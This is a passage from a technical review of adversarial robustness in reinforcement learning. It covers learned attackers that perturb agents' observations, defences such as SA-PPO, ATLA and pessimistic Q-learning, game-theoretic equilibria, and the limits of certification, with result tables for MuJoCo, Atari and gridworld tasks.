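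*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, tests what happens when an agent trains directly against its strongest adversary. The table combines results from the two papers, which use the same tasks and budgets. Each entry gives the reward without an attack, followed by the lowest reward under six attacks, two of which train an adversary by reinforcement learning. For CAR-PPO, the table shows whichever of two versions did better under attack.

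| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | Strongest adversary | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081; 79 | 3,518; 1,286 | 2,101; 1,001 | 3,566; 1,990 |
| Walker2d | 4,622; 336 | 4,875; 997 | 2,095; 1,270 | 4,755; 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048; −213 | 4,780; 1,443 | 1,412; 1,079 | 5,053; 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381; −3,107 | 5,367; 2,355 | 1,709; 1,648 | 5,029; 3,099 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the reward earned without an attack by 32 to 72 percent. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this to the search for a good policy getting stuck, because the strongest adversary creates many policies that are robust but earn little and that no small change improves. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training and did consistently better than always training against the strongest adversary.

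CAR-PPO has the highest reward under attack on all four tasks and loses little or no reward without an attack. Its lead on Walker2d depends heavily on a parameter that controls how strongly training concentrates on the largest errors. The best of three settings gave the 4,303, and the other two gave 1,098 and 1,362. On Ant, all three settings gave between 2,776 and 3,197.

The 2020 penalty is still in use. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, combines it with a learned adversary, using the original budgets for Hopper and Walker2d and a weight of 0.3. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) tests perturbation sets other than the usual ball on robust agents, including SA-PPO.

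## Solving the attacker's problem approximately with reinforcement learning

A weak attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. For most robots and video games, the attack MDP is too large to solve exactly, so researchers use reinforcement learning to train an adversary on it.

Part of the guarantee still holds. An adversary that maximises its return in the attack MDP does the most damage possible, so the learner is at least trained on the right objective. Sun and colleagues proved in 2021 that several standard attacks can miss the worst adversary even if they optimise their own objectives perfectly. In the trap example, MAD's objective does not favour $Y$ over $X$, because both change the victim's action completely. But training the learned adversary is not guaranteed to reach the maximum, which is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they introduced their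 version of the attack in 2021.

### How the adversary learns

Russo and Proutiere had already trained adversaries with DDPG. Zhang and colleagues used PPO and took on larger simulated robots. They freeze the victim and treat it as part of the environment, and then repeat these steps:

1. The adversary's network reads the true state $s$ and draws a perturbation vector $\Delta$.
2. The algorithm projects $s + \Delta$ into $B(s)$ to get the false observation $\hat{s}$. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball it clips each coordinate, so with a budget of 0.075 a proposed change of 0.2 becomes 0.075.
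3. The victim acts on $\hat{s}$. The environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ and pays the victim a reward $r$.
4. The algorithm stores $s$, $\Delta$, $-r$ and $s'$. After each batch, PPO updates the adversary's network.

The projection makes the penalty $C$ unnecessary, since the victim never receives a forbidden observation. Training doesn't require calculating $\hat{r}$ or $\hat{p}$ either, because $-r$ averages to $\hat{r}(s,\hat{s})$ over many visits, and the victim and the environment produce next states that follow $\hat{p}$.

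The method doesn't require the victim's gradients or access to its network, but the attacker must observe the true states and rewards and run the victim for a large number of episodes. This is easy in a simulator and much harder with a robot that belongs to someone else.

PPO can produce a weak adversary if its settings, such as the learning rates and how strongly it encourages random exploration, are poorly chosen. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each victim and reported the victim's lowest reward against any of them.

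### Weak networks and weak policies

An attack can exploit a network that responds erratically to small changes in its input, or a policy that leaves no room for error. The victim in the gridworld described earlier has only the second weakness. It looks up its actions in an exact table, and the adversary still repeatedly drives it into a trap. This victim needs a different policy, because it has no network to smooth. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of the same limit on Hopper, where they tried increasingly heavy smoothness penalties on SA-PPO. At the heaviest weight, the agent earned only 1,436 without an attack, compared with 3,705 at the weight they chose. No weight gave as much reward under attack as training against a learned adversary did.

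The gridworld example proves that a policy can be weak in itself, but not that this weakness explains most of the reward robots lose under attack. Misreporting a position by a whole cell is a large error on a small map, whereas the attacker's budget for a robot is a small fraction of each reading's normal range. For Atari, Zhang and colleagues think the network is the main cause, which is consistent with budgets too small to move any visible object on the screen.

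### Robots that run backwards

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned adversary with five other attacks: random noise, the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, MAD, Robust Sarsa, and an attack that trains a copy of the victim and then attacks the copy. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, and its fourth column shows the reward under the most damaging of these five attacks.

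| Task | Victim | No attack | Best of five earlier attacks | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

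In Ant and HalfCheetah, agents earn reward mainly for moving forwards. Robust Sarsa, the best earlier attack on both tasks, made the ordinary agents more or less stop, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. Keeping a robot moving backwards takes a long series of coordinated errors. Robust Sarsa probably fails to produce one because it picks each false observation separately, using estimates of how well the victim does when it carries on as usual, which means running forwards.

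The agents trained with the smoothness penalty held up far better, but less well than expected from the earlier attacks. Their measured loss, as a share of the reward without an attack, rose from 18 to 35 percent on Walker2d, from about 20 to 41 percent on Ant, and from 10 to 17 percent on HalfCheetah. The loss on Hopper hardly changed, because Robust Sarsa had already removed 70 percent of the reward.

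### The size of the adversary's action space

The adversary's actions are observations, so at each step it must choose as many numbers as the victim has inputs: 11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant, and 28,224 for an Atari agent that reads four screens. An adversary trained with reinforcement learning has to find good perturbations by trying random ones and repeating those that are followed by low rewards for the victim, but when there are many inputs, a random perturbation has almost no effect.

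The linear score from the first section shows how fast this gets worse. Suppose the score has $n$ inputs with weights of equal size. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the score in proportion to $n$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The best perturbation therefore shifts the score about 3 times as much as a typical random one for Hopper, 11 times as much for Ant and 168 times as much for Atari. An adversary that starts with random perturbations on Atari sees hardly any evidence that its choices matter.

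Sun and colleagues found this in practice when they trained the 2021 adversary against ordinary DQN agents on Atari with tiny budgets. It reduced the score from 21 to 20 in Pong and from 46,278 to 43,615 in RoadRunner. The simple gradient attack of Huang and colleagues, which does no planning, reduced the same agents' scores to −10 and 17,012.

Their own attack, PA-AD, searches over the victim's actions instead. A learned "director" chooses which action the victim should take, or in which direction its action probabilities should move. An "actor", which is not learned, then uses the victim's gradients to find an observation in $B(s)$ that moves the victim toward that choice. On Atari, the director therefore chooses one action rather than thousands of pixel values. With the same number of training steps as the 2021 adversary, PA-AD reduced the score to −21 in Pong and to 0 in RoadRunner. However,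 the attacker needs the victim's network to compute the gradients.

### What a failed attack proves

The worst-case value $\tilde{V}$ is a minimum over all permitted adversaries, so any one of them gives an upper bound on it:

$$\tilde{V}(s) \le V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) \quad \text{for every } \nu \text{ that stays within } B.$$

The same holds for undiscounted episode totals like those in the table. A successful attack proves that the agent can do at least this badly, but an attack may fail either because the agent is robust or because the search was poor. In the Atari results, testing the Pong agent with only the 2021 adversary would have wrongly suggested that it was nearly invulnerable.

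Similarly, Robust Sarsa reduced the reward of the SA-PPO agent for Ant to 3,412, the learned adversary reduced it to 2,511, and PA-AD reduced it to −1,296 with the same budget. All three numbers are correct upper bounds on the agent's worst-case reward, but the first two were poor estimates of its robustness. PA-AD is not always the stronger attack. Against the ordinary HalfCheetah agent, it reduced the reward only to −356, so the older result of −660 is still the better bound.

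This also affects comparisons between defences. If agent A scores 3,000 under attack and agent B scores 2,000, A may be more robust, or the attacker may have found a weaker attack against A because good ones were harder to find. Proving that A is more robust requires a lower bound on A's reward under the optimal attack that exceeds the upper bound on B's.

Sampling error complicates this slightly, because the inequality is about expected reward and a test gives an average over a limited number of episodes. For SA-PPO on Walker2d, the rewards under the learned adversary had a standard deviation of 1,136, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 160. With 100 equally strong adversaries, each tested on 50 episodes, the lowest average would be about 400 below the true expected reward by chance alone. Running the adversary with the lowest average again on fresh episodes removes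 this bias.

Lower bounds must come from an exact solution or from certification. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain why certification is hard. Deciding exactly whether a network ever picks an unsafe action within a set of inputs is NP-hard. Faster methods overestimate what the network might do, and the overestimates grow over many time steps. Certifying each step separately is not enough, since an agent that is robust at every step can still reach an unsafe state as small errors accumulate.

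Policy smoothing gives a lower bound on the return over a whole episode. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such bounds to a risk-averse measure of return. They find that some risk aversion in training raises the certified bound, while too much lowers it. Like the smoothing bound described earlier, theirs assumes that the agent adds noise to its observations and that the attacker has a single budget for the entire episode.

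A rough calculation shows how far this is from the robot tests. A perturbation of 0.075 in each of Hopper's 11 readings for 1,000 steps has a total size of $0.075 \times \sqrt{11{,}000} \approx 7.9$. Under the bound that *CAMP in the Odyssey* describes, limiting the change in any outcome's probability to 10 percentage points requires noise with a standard deviation about four times that size, or about 31. (The slightly looser Pinsker's inequality would require five times.) The normalised readings have a standard deviation of about 1, so the noise would be about 31 times as large as their normal variation. Agents like these currently have no useful lower bound, so any judgement of their robustness depends on how hard the attackers tried.

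### Making the search harder to fool

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 of the PA-AD type, 600 of the 2021 type and 432 based on Robust Sarsa. By their count, earlier work typically used between 30 and 216. They trained six defences, attacked each with 432 settings of PA-AD, and found that the strongest 5 percent of settings overlapped little from one defence to another. An attacker tuned against one defence may therefore be a poor test of another, and a new defence can look good because nobody has tuned an attacker against it.

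Andam and colleagues also object to averaging over attackers. In one of their comparisons, an agent ranked first by both mean and median return even though some attackers could reduce its return to almost nothing. The mean over attackers is a valid upper bound on the worst-case return, but the minimum is always at least as tight. They recommend reporting the minimum, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers if a single extreme result seems too harsh a standard.

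How robust agents trained with the smoothness penalty appear depends on the scale of the test. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), a companion paper that also corrects the constant in Theorem 5, reports that the reward of such agents fell under attack from 4,903 to 3,796 on HalfCheetah, from 3,555 to 1,129 on Hopper, and from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d. These agents come from a new implementation and a newer version of the simulator, so the drop on Walker2d does not show that the 2021 agents were equally fragile. On Hopper and Walker2d, the 2021 type of adversary produced the lowest scores, not PA-AD, so with enough tuning the older attack is still competitive when there are few inputs. A full test of one method on one task took about 1,382 hours of processor time.

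Other checks need fewer resources. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) repeats its gradient attack from five random starting points and keeps the worst result, because a single start can miss the most harmful perturbation. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library, runs each attack against each defence over a range of budgets and random seeds, and fixes the seed of every episode so that others can repeat the test.

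The attacker must also be designed for its victim. If the victim has memory, the attack MDP has to include that memory in its state. Venkatesh and colleagues tested an agent that remembers which true states are consistent with its observations so far. On a small grid, attackers that saw only the true state lowered the agent's average score to −159, while those that also saw its memory lowered it to −435, as expected.

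Even these attackers were far from the worst case. The agent is so cautious that it averaged −687 with no attack. An adversary can always leave the observations unchanged, and in 268 of 500 runs the agent scored lower that way than under any of the 21 learned attackers. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore count "no attack" as one of the attacks when they report the worst score.

Venkatesh and colleagues had a different problem with CartPole, where the agent earns reward for as long as it keeps a pole upright. Against four of five agents, the attacker never made the pole fall during training, so it had nothing to learn from. They call such attackers vacuous and do not count their failure as evidence of robustness. They also trained attackers that earned reward for tilting the pole and pushing the cart off centre. This changes the attacker's objective, so even an attacker that is optimal for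 the new objective might not be the worst one for the victim. The victim's real score under such an attack is still a valid upper bound on its worst-case score.

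## Choosing a policy when the attacker will respond to it

The adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process only because the victim's policy stays fixed. A victim that expects an attack has to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, given that the adversary will respond to its choice. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but an SA-MDP may have none.

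### No memoryless policy is best from every state

The three-state example proves this. Action $A_1$ keeps the victim in its current state and earns 1 in $S_2$ and $S_3$. Action $A_2$ moves the victim to another state and earns 1 in $S_1$. The adversary may show the victim any state at any time. Always playing $A_1$ earns the maximum of 100 when the victim starts in $S_2$ or $S_3$.

Any memoryless policy that matches this must play $A_1$ on every observation. If it played $A_1$ with probability $p < 1$ on seeing some state, the adversary could show that state forever, and the victim's first reward from $S_3$ would average only $p$. But starting from $S_1$, a policy that always plays $A_1$ never leaves and earns nothing, whereas choosing evenly at random earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best from all three states, which is Theorem 4 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

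The same trick determines the best memoryless policy from each starting state. If the adversary always shows the same state, any memoryless policy becomes a constant one, which plays $A_1$ with the same probability everywhere. So for a given starting state, no memoryless policy does better than the best constant policy. From $S_2$ or $S_3$, that policy always plays $A_1$. From $S_1$, it plays $A_1$ with probability about 0.9 and earns 60.7.

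Randomising can also be worthwhile, which it never is in an ordinary Markov decision process. A victim that plays $A_1$ with probability 0.8 whatever it sees is immune to attack, and its Bellman equations are

$$V(S_1) = 0.8 \times 0.99\,V(S_1) + 0.2\,[1 + 0.99\,V(S_2)],$$

$$V(S_2) = 0.8\,[1 + 0.99\,V(S_2)] + 0.2 \times 0.99\,V(S_3),$$

$$V(S_3) = 0.8\,[1 + 0.99\,V(S_3)] + 0.2 \times 0.99\,V(S_1).$$

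The solution is about 59, 61 and 60. Under attack, none of the eight deterministic policies earns more than about 34 from $S_1$, so none does at least as well as the random policy from all three states. This is an example of the situation in Theorem 3 of the same paper. But if all three starting states are equally likely, always staying earns more on average than the random policy, 66.7 compared with 60.

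### One observation, several true states

The adversary can choose the worst observation for each true state separately, but the victim must choose one action distribution for each observation and use it in every true state where the adversary may show that observation. In the example, playing $A_2$ more often on seeing $S_1$ helps when the true state is $S_1$ and hurts when the adversary shows $S_1$ in $S_3$.

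The Bellman equation for the best policy takes a maximum over actions in each state. This only works if the agent can change its action in one state without changing its actions in others. In an SA-MDP, a change that raises the value of one state can lower the value of another. The adversary may then switch to different observations, so that different states share each one. The intrinsic SA-MDP avoids the conflict between states by forbidding false observations whose best action differs from the true state's.

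### Fixing the adversary instead

Against a fixed adversary, the victim faces a partially observable process. The best policy for it generally uses memory, because past observations and actions help narrow down the true state.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2021 on their gridworld with traps. They fixed the adversary that was optimal against a memoryless victim and solved the resulting problem with SARSOP, a standard solver for partially observable problems. The resulting controller had eight internal memory states and earned close to the maximum reward under the same attack. This does not make the controller robust, because an adversary that knew about it could choose a different attack.

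In the three-state example, a victim and an adversary that keep responding perfectly to each other would cycle forever. Start with the victim that takes the right action in every state when it sees accurately. The optimal adversary shows it $S_2$ in $S_1$, and $S_1$ in the other two states. If this adversary stays fixed, a victim that plays $A_2$ on seeing $S_2$ and $A_1$ on seeing $S_1$ earns 100 from every state. Its action on seeing $S_3$ makes no difference, since this adversary never shows $S_3$, so suppose it plays $A_2$. The best attack on this new victim is to show it the true state, which makes it act wrongly in every state and earn nothing. Against a truthful adversary, the original policy is best again.

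### Alternating training

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless turned the idea into a training method in 2021. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), PPO updates the adversary on one batch of experience while the agent stays fixed, then updates the agent while the adversary stays fixed, and repeats. Neither ever responds perfectly to the other. Zhang and colleagues report that training settled down reliably on all four of their tasks, but they have no proof that it must.

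They gave the agent a memory using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The learned adversary used at test time also had an LSTM when the agent did. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. Each table entry gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the lowest of the average rewards under six kinds of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
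|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, no memory | 3,705; 1,076 | 4,487; 2,908 | 4,292; 2,511 | 3,632; 3,028 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060; 784 | 2,785; 1,259 | 5,696; −513 | 5,609; −886 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559; 976 | 3,138; 2,213 | 4,894; 33 | 5,417; 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487; 1,224 | 3,920; 3,219 | 5,612; 716 | 5,766; 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291; 1,772 | 3,842; 3,239 | 5,359; 3,765 | 6,157; 4,806 |

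Memory alone barely improved robustness, because training without an adversary gives an agent no incentive to learn to use its history against one. With alternating training, memory raised the reward under attack on every task. The paper's text states that ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the reported results it is slightly behind on Hopper and well behind on Walker2d, and only ATLA with memory is ahead.

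The best agents combined alternating training with the smoothness penalty. The penalty helped most on Ant, the task with the most sensor readings, where it raised the reward under attack from 716 to 3,765. This fits the distinction Zhang and colleagues draw between weak networks and weak policies.

### What memory can and cannot fix

In the three-state example, a victim that knows its starting state can do much better with a little memory. From $S_1$, it can play $A_2$ once and $A_1$ from then on. This earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100, compared with 60.7 for the best memoryless policy. The victim only has to remember whether it has already moved, and no adversary can interfere because the victim ignores its observations.

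If all three starting states are equally likely, memory does not help the victim. The adversary can show $S_1$ at every step, so the victim learns nothing. $A_1$ leaves each state as it is and $A_2$ sends each state to a different one, so the three states remain equally likely whatever the victim does. At each step, $A_1$ earns 2/3 on average and $A_2$ earns 1/3. The victim's best policy is therefore to always play $A_1$, which has a value of 66.7.

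Zhang and colleagues had left open whether some policy with memory could be best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same example in September 2026 to prove that it cannot. Suppose the adversary shows $S_1$ at every step. To earn 100 from $S_3$, the victim must play $A_1$ every time. If the victim starts in $S_1$, where the observation is accurate, it sees the same history, so it again plays $A_1$ every time and earns nothing.

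The proof assumes that the victim never sees its rewards, which is normal for a trained policy in use. A victim that did see them could play $A_1$ once and tell from the reward whether it was in $S_1$. If so, it could then play $A_2$ once and $A_1$ from then on. This policy earns 99 from $S_1$ and 100 from the other two states. The theorem would still hold, since 100 is possible from $S_1$ too, but the victim would lose only one point because of the conflict.

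### Equilibria for a given start

Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore fix the probabilities of the starting states and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. They prove that one always exists in a finite SA-MDP when both players can base their choices on their full histories. A victim strategy is part of an equilibrium exactly when it has the highest worst-case value for those starting probabilities. For a finite number of steps, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers any finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The result extends to endless play because discounting makes rewards far in the future negligible.

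An adversary with memory can be more damaging when the victim also has memory. In a two-step example, the victim first moves left or right. Moving left leads to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, and moving right leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$. The victim then sees a report of its state and decides whether to bet that it is in $s_2$. A correct bet earns 2 and a wrong one loses 2. Passing loses 1 in $s_2$ and nothing elsewhere. The adversary may tell the truth, or report $s_1$ as $s_2$, $s_2$ as $s_3$, and $s_3$ as $s_1$.

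If the adversary remembers the victim's move, it can report $s_3$ after every move to the left and $s_2$ after every move to the right. The report then carries no information, and the victim can do no better than bet at even odds, for a value of 0. A memoryless adversary has to treat $s_2$ the same way after both moves. Reporting it as $s_3$ reveals the state after a move to the right, and reporting it truthfully reveals the state after a move to the left. The best memoryless adversary does each half the time, and a victim that knows this can earn 0.25.

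The paper also wrongly lists a pair of memoryless strategies with the value 0.25 as an equilibrium. In that pair, the victim moves left, bets when it sees $s_2$ and passes when it sees $s_3$, so the adversary could bring the value down to −0.5 by always reporting $s_2$ as $s_3$. The victim can earn 0.25 if a memoryless adversary has to commit to its rule first.

### Solving the game in half-steps

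To compute an equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only its own actions and observations. Horák and colleagues had published a solver for these games in 2023, but it requires both players to act at the same time, whereas in an SA-MDP the victim acts after seeing what the adversary shows it.

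The conversion splits each time step into two half-steps:

1. The adversary picks an observation from $B(s)$, and the victim has only a dummy action. The game moves to a copy of $s$, and the victim sees the observation.
2. The victim picks its real action, and the adversary has only a dummy action. The environment moves to the next state as usual and pays the reward.

Two half-steps have to discount as much as one full step, so the discount factor becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The reward for step $t$ arrives at half-step $2t+1$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ gives it the right weight:

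$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{2t+1} \times \frac{R}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^t R.$$

Every pair of strategies has the same value in both games, so an equilibrium of one is an equilibrium of the other.

The solver treats the value of the game as a function of the victim's belief about the true state. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on this function, starting from the lowest and highest totals the rewards allow. In each round, it plays the game forward from the given start, following the branch with the largest gap between the bounds, weighted by the branch's probability. At each belief it reaches, it solves a linear programme for one step of the game and uses the result to tighten the bounds. It stops when the bounds at the start differ by at most a chosen $\epsilon$.

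The lower bound comes with a victim strategy that earns at least that much against every permitted adversary, including ones with memory. The upper bound comes with an adversary strategy that holds the victim to at most that much. The two strategies form an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching.

### How far the exact method reaches

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and so does the solver's running time. Kaplowitz and colleagues measured the running time on randomly generated games with four actions, in which the adversary could report a neighbouring state.

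| Steps | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 37 minutes |

The largest game needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, a robot task with 1,000 steps is far out of reach.

They also solved the first 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, each lasting 30 frames. In the standard game, the agent could succeed with a fixed list of actions, without looking at the screen, for the same reason that a victim with a known start is safe in the three-state example. To make the agent need its observations, Kaplowitz and colleagues ran the game for random lengths of time until they found two starting screens similar enough for the adversary to show one in place of the other. The agent started from each with equal probability.

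The value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 with an adversary when both players were memoryless, and 0.817 with an adversary when both used their histories. Giving both players memory removed about three fifths of the loss, because the agent could work out from later screens where it really was. The solver took two seconds, since many histories in this game lead to equivalent situations. Kaplowitz and colleagues note that memory could just as well favour the adversary in other games, as it does in the betting example.

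### When the victim commits first

McMahan and colleagues describe the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim first commits to a policy $\pi$ and the attacker then picks a best response according to its own reward $g$, which need not be the opposite of the victim's. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the victim assumes the attacker will pick the one that is worst for the victim. When the attacker only wants to minimise the victim's reward, the solution coincides with a Nash equilibrium, so the victim loses no reward by committing first.

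The model of this game takes the meta-MDP that describes an attacker's choices within a time step and adds a fifth part, in which the victim chooses its action. The discount factor per transition is then $\gamma^{1/5}$.

Finding a good defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, even if both players are memoryless and the victim will accept any policy within a fixed distance of the best. The proof starts with any partially observable problem in which each state $s$ produces a single observation $o(s)$, and sets $B(s) = \{o(s)\}$. This leaves the adversary no choice, so the best defence is the best policy for the original problem, which is already NP-hard to approximate. The difficulty therefore comes from having to act on ambiguous observations, and it remains even when no attacker chooses them.

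The problem becomes tractable if the victim sees the true state and the attacker can change only states, actions or rewards. The two players then take turns with full information, so in an episode of fixed length the victim can work backwards from the last step. In each state, it calculates how the attacker would respond to each action and picks the action that leaves it best off. It does not need to randomise, because the attacker sees its action before responding. The calculation takes polynomial time, even if the attacker has goals of its own.

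On the grid with lava, this defence produces a policy that takes a path between the two regions where the attacker can act and keeps its value of 3 under the strongest attack. The method does not cover observation attacks in general, but this path is safe from them too because it never enters either region.

### Assuming the worst about the true state

Since the exact methods don't scale, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng proposed an approximate one in 2024, which they call belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. Here the belief is a set of states, with no probabilities attached. As Venkatesh and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a set $M$ of the true states that are consistent with everything it has seen and done. On seeing $\hat{s}$, it discards every state in $M$ that could not have produced $\hat{s}$. It then picks the action with the best worst case over the states that remain:

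$$\arg\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m,a).$$

Suppose two states remain in $M$. Going left is worth 8 in the first and −10 in the second, and going right is worth 3 and 2, respectively. The agent goes right. After acting, it replaces each state in $M$ with the states the action could lead to from there. If the agent knows the environment's rules and the adversary's limits, $M$ always contains the true state.

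Training uses the same pessimism. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate for the last action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The pessimistic version replaces this last term with

$$\gamma \max_{a'} \min_{m \in M'} Q(m,a'),$$

where $M'$ contains the possible next states that lie within the adversary's reach of the true one. Training takes place in a simulator, so the algorithm can use the true state there even though the agent will not see it later.

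Sun and Zheng show that this update is not a contraction in general, so there may be no set of values for it to converge to. If $M'$ were fixed for each state, the argument for ordinary value iteration would still work, because taking a minimum or maximum over a fixed set never increases the largest difference between two $Q$-functions. But $M'$ depends on the agent's history, which depends on the current values of $Q$. A small change in $Q$ can change an action and therefore $M'$, and the same state can have different targets on different visits. Even if training converges, the learned values need not be the true values of the pessimistic policy.

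### Is the protection in the training or in the decision rule?

The method is pessimistic both when it learns and when it acts. Acting pessimistically takes extra computation, because the agent has to update and search $M$ at every decision. If pessimistic training were what made the agent robust, the agent could skip that computation. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two effects with a variant called PB-GT, which gathers experience under attack using the pessimistic decision rule but learns with the ordinary target. They tested the values learned by each method with both the pessimistic rule and the ordinary greedy rule, which trusts the observation.

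The main test was a 5 by 5 grid where the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for finding gold and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. The adversary could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. In each of 500 runs, an agent learned for 2,000 episodes without an attack, and each method then trained its own copy of that agent for 500 more. The last column gives the lowest score in each run, across 21 learned attackers and no attack, averaged over all runs.

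| Learning target | Decision rule | No attack | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no attacks | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary (PB-GT) | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary (PB-GT) | Pessimistic | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | −687 | −744 |

Training under attack with the ordinary target made almost no difference. The pessimistic decision rule did better than the greedy one in 90 percent of runs with the pessimistic values and in 76 percent with the PB-GT values. Under the pessimistic rule, the pessimistic values did better than the PB-GT values in 65 percent of runs. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the decision rule.

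The averages on this grid support that less clearly. Switching PB-GT from the greedy rule to the pessimistic rule gains 102 points, and then switching to the pessimistic target gains another 104. In the opposite order, switching to the pessimistic target loses 25 points, and then switching to the pessimistic rule gains 231. The pessimistic target therefore helps only in combination with the pessimistic rule, and the gain attributed to each depends on which is added first.

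All the scores under attack are also poor, since an agent that wanders until time runs out scores about −1,000. Even without an attack, the pessimistic agent had to consider between three and four possible cells at a typical step. On such a small map, some of those cells are often next to the bomb, and about 70 percent of the agent's episodes ran out of time. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the pessimistic rule only when the set of possible cells is large or the best two actions are close in value.

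Two other tests give stronger evidence for the decision rule. One uses a continuous version of the grid, where the agent moves 0.5 at a time and the attack budget is 0.25. The agent calculates the set $M$, here a rectangle, from the known rules of movement. Over five runs, against attackers trained on each agent, agents using the pessimistic values scored −0.1 with the pessimistic rule and −15.1 with the greedy rule. Agents using the PB-GT values scored 2.3 and −17.6 respectively, so the pessimistic target did not improve the score under the pessimistic rule.

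This result depended on the agent's use of earlier observations. In the full comparison of ten runs, the pessimistic agent scored 1.3 under attack. A version that considered every state within the attacker's budget of the latest observation, but ignored earlier observations, scored −28.2, which was worse than the −18.1 of an ordinary agent with no defence.

In CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues applied the pessimistic rule to an ordinary agent without retraining it. With a budget of 0.05, the pessimistic rule scored the maximum of 500 under both random noise and a random search for harmful observations, while the greedy rule scored about 300 under each. A smaller test used two agents, a budget of 0.1, and attacks on the pole's sensors. The lowest score over nine attacks averaged 140 with the pessimistic rule and 11 with the greedy rule.

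The pessimistic rule took about 34 times as long per decision in CartPole, but still only about a millisecond. In both tests, the agent needed an exact model of the environment to update its set. The learned attackers could not see that set, unlike some on the small grid.

### Several victims

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* studies games in which adversaries alter the observations of several agents. According to Kaplowitz and colleagues, it finds that such games can lack both an optimal policy and a robust form of Nash equilibrium. A game with one victim is a special case, so the three-state example already shows that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state.

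McMahan and colleagues point out that their results also hold when the victims work as a team against one attacker. The attacker can treat the team as a single victim whose action is a list of everyone's actions. The number of these joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team, and ten victims with four actions each have about a million.

The team may also need to coordinate its random choices. Suppose two robots must take the same one of two routes, and the attacker must not be able to predict which. If each robot tossed its own coin, they would choose different routes half the time, so they need a shared coin toss whose result the attacker cannot see in advance.
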